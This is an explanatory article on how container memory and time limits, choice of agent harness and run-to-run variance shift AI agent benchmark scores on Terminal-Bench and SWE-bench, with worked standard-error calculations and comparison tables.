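Tripling the limits reduced the infrastructure errors (p < 0.001), but the success rate rose by no more than chance could explain. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits altogether reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost four points, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory.

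Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction in its other models, though its size varied. It did not rigorously test other companies' models. On 227 software-fixing problems from SWE-bench, which need less memory, providing five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

### How a limit becomes a failed task

Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a computer's resources. The evaluator sets two amounts of memory, one that the container is guaranteed and one at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had made the two equal, so a brief spike above the guaranteed amount could shut the container down.

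Agents produce such spikes when they install packages or run test suites. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports changes in memory use of up to 2.9 GB within one second. If a spike crosses the hard limit, the system shuts down the container and the attempt fails, even if the agent was close to a correct solution. The official leaderboard used a provider that allowed short overruns.

A limit can also favour one way of working over another. In a Terminal-Bench task about fitting a statistical network, some models first install a large set of data-science packages. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Both approaches can work if the container has enough memory for the installation.

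Time limits have similar effects. In September 2025, the Terminal-Bench team replaced one company's leaderboard score with a footnote because the company had changed the time limits, which the team compared to giving a student extra time in an exam. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing both the memory and the time limits raised scores on version 2 by about 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks. Version 2 has 89 tasks, so a model that goes from always failing five of them to always passing them gains 5.6 points.

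Evaluators can leave infrastructure failures out of the score, but they may lose a lot of data. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, excluded about 27% of attempts from its analysis of failures because of infrastructure problems. It kept attempts that timed out, which was the main kind of failure for the weakest agents.

### Why Anthropic chose three points

Anthropic's advice applies until the setups behind two scores are documented and matched. Anthropic gives no exact calculation for the three points but names two sources of uncertainty. Moderate differences in resources moved the score by just under two points, and simple confidence intervals span another one or two, for a total of about three or four.

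The advice therefore has a better basis than CrossEval's threshold, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Anthropic doesn't treat a lead of more than three points as proof of anything. Scores under its most extreme settings differed by six points, so even a five-point lead between agents run on unmatched setups could come from the hardware. Matching the setups removes that explanation, but the lead could still be due to chance.

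Anthropic's allowance for chance also looks low for an ordinary leaderboard entry. With five tries at each of 89 tasks and a success rate of 65%, the standard error is 2.3 points even if all 445 tries are independent. A 95% interval would extend more than four points in each direction.

A three-point gap also means different things on different versions of the benchmark. According to the Terminal-Bench team, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on the harder version 3.0, with the same agent software.

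### Neighbouring ranks and repeated tries

A separate analysis, posted on an online forum, compared 26 agents using their public results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with at least five tries per task. It treated the 89 tasks as a sample from a larger population and corrected for testing all 325 pairs of agents. Of the 25 pairs adjacent in the ranking, 24 were statistically indistinguishable. The agents ranked fifth to thirteenth all scored between 62% and 67%.

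The leaderboard still separates agents with larger score gaps, since the analysis found significant differences in 77% of all pairs. The analysis calls the other 23% equivalent but didn't run an equivalence test, so some of those pairs may have real differences that 89 tasks are too few to detect.

The analysis also found that treating every try as independent would make the confidence intervals only about half as wide. Tries at the same task tend to have the same outcome. An agent that can't solve a task once will often fail all five times, and the later failures say little about how it would do on other tasks. If p is the success rate, n the number of tasks, m the number of tries per task and ρ the correlation between tries at the same task, the standard error is

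√(p(1 − p) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)/n).

More tries reduce only the term (1 − ρ)/m, while more tasks reduce the whole expression. The forum analysis found correlations of 0.5 to 0.8. With a correlation of 0.65 and a success rate of 65%, the formula gives:

| Tasks | Tries per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 1 | 5.1 points |
| 89 | 5 | 4.3 points |
| 89 | Unlimited | 4.1 points |
| 445 | 1 | 2.3 points |

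The second and fourth rows require the same number of tries, but spreading them over new tasks nearly halves the standard error. A paired comparison of two agents would be more precise than these figures suggest.

Repeated tries are still useful for measuring an agent's consistency. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. With identical settings, the same agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a reported two- or three-point improvement from a single run could easily be luck.

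A published margin may cover only this variation between runs. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, which has 66 tasks, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8%, with a margin of 3.1 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 61.8%, with a margin of 2.9. If five tries at a task are about as consistent as in the table above, a 95% margin for Opus that also covered the choice of tasks would be about ten points.

### The effect of agent software

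Agent software, also called a scaffold or harness, gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1 lists six models both with their developers' own software and with Terminus 2, which the benchmark's team wrote:

| Model | Developer's software | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
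| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

The published margins of error are between 2.0 and 2.9 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The choice of software can also change which of two models scores higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by 4.4 points with Google's software but trails it by 4.1 with Terminus 2.

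Epoch AI gives similar figures for SWE-bench Verified, where changing the agent software changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers this the largest influence in a benchmark's setup and calls the effect of the computing environment moderate by comparison. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports a larger gap in an older example. DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% of the problems with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with different software.

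Other results show smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, each with three kinds of agent software, on 642 coding tasks. Each model's best and worst scores differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two models solved at least 95% of the tasks with all three kinds of software, so their scores had little room to vary.

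*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that the choice of model mattered 5.2 times as much as the choice of agent software. The models ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so we should expect large differences between them. The software effects still spanned about nine points, enough to reorder models with similar scores.

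### Why more tasks can't remove a setup effect

All these studies compare models, agents or setups. None of them asks whether one model is better at coding than at reasoning, so they don't provide a threshold for that comparison. What carries over is a limited point about where a gap can come from:

measured gap = true gap + difference in setup effects + chance.

Adding questions shrinks only the last term. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro scored 70% on a reasoning test that needs no agent software, and an evaluator used its Terminal-Bench result as its coding score. The coding score would be 4.4 points above the reasoning score if the model ran with Terminus 2, but 3.7 points below it with Google's software. Using a three-point threshold, the evaluator would call coding the model's stronger capability in the first case and its weaker one in the second.

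*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured a related limit for rankings of models on nine agent benchmarks, most of which had only two kinds of agent software. Rankings of particular combinations of model and software had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the models themselves, whatever the software, had reliabilities of only 0.15 to 0.84. The paper estimated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because the extra tasks would still run on the same few kinds of software.

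CrossEval is less exposed to this problem because most of its prompts ask for a written answer, with no container or time limit. The closest equivalent in CrossEval is the choice of judge, which also shifts coding scores more than reasoning scores.

Using the same setup for both capabilities helps, but the setup may still affect their scores differently. A memory limit can stop a coding agent from installing its tools without affecting a reasoning test. A better check is to run both tests under several reasonable setups and see whether the gap persists. If the gap changes sign, the evaluator can still say which capability scores higher in a particular product, but not which is stronger in the model itself.

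Terminal-Bench has since made part of this check routine. In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team fixed 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, including eight whose resource limits were too tight for at least one valid approach. For version 4.0, the team adopted Anthropic's method of running the tasks with generous resources, then choosing limits that didn't affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. This removes most of the doubt about memory and time, but the entries still use different agent software.
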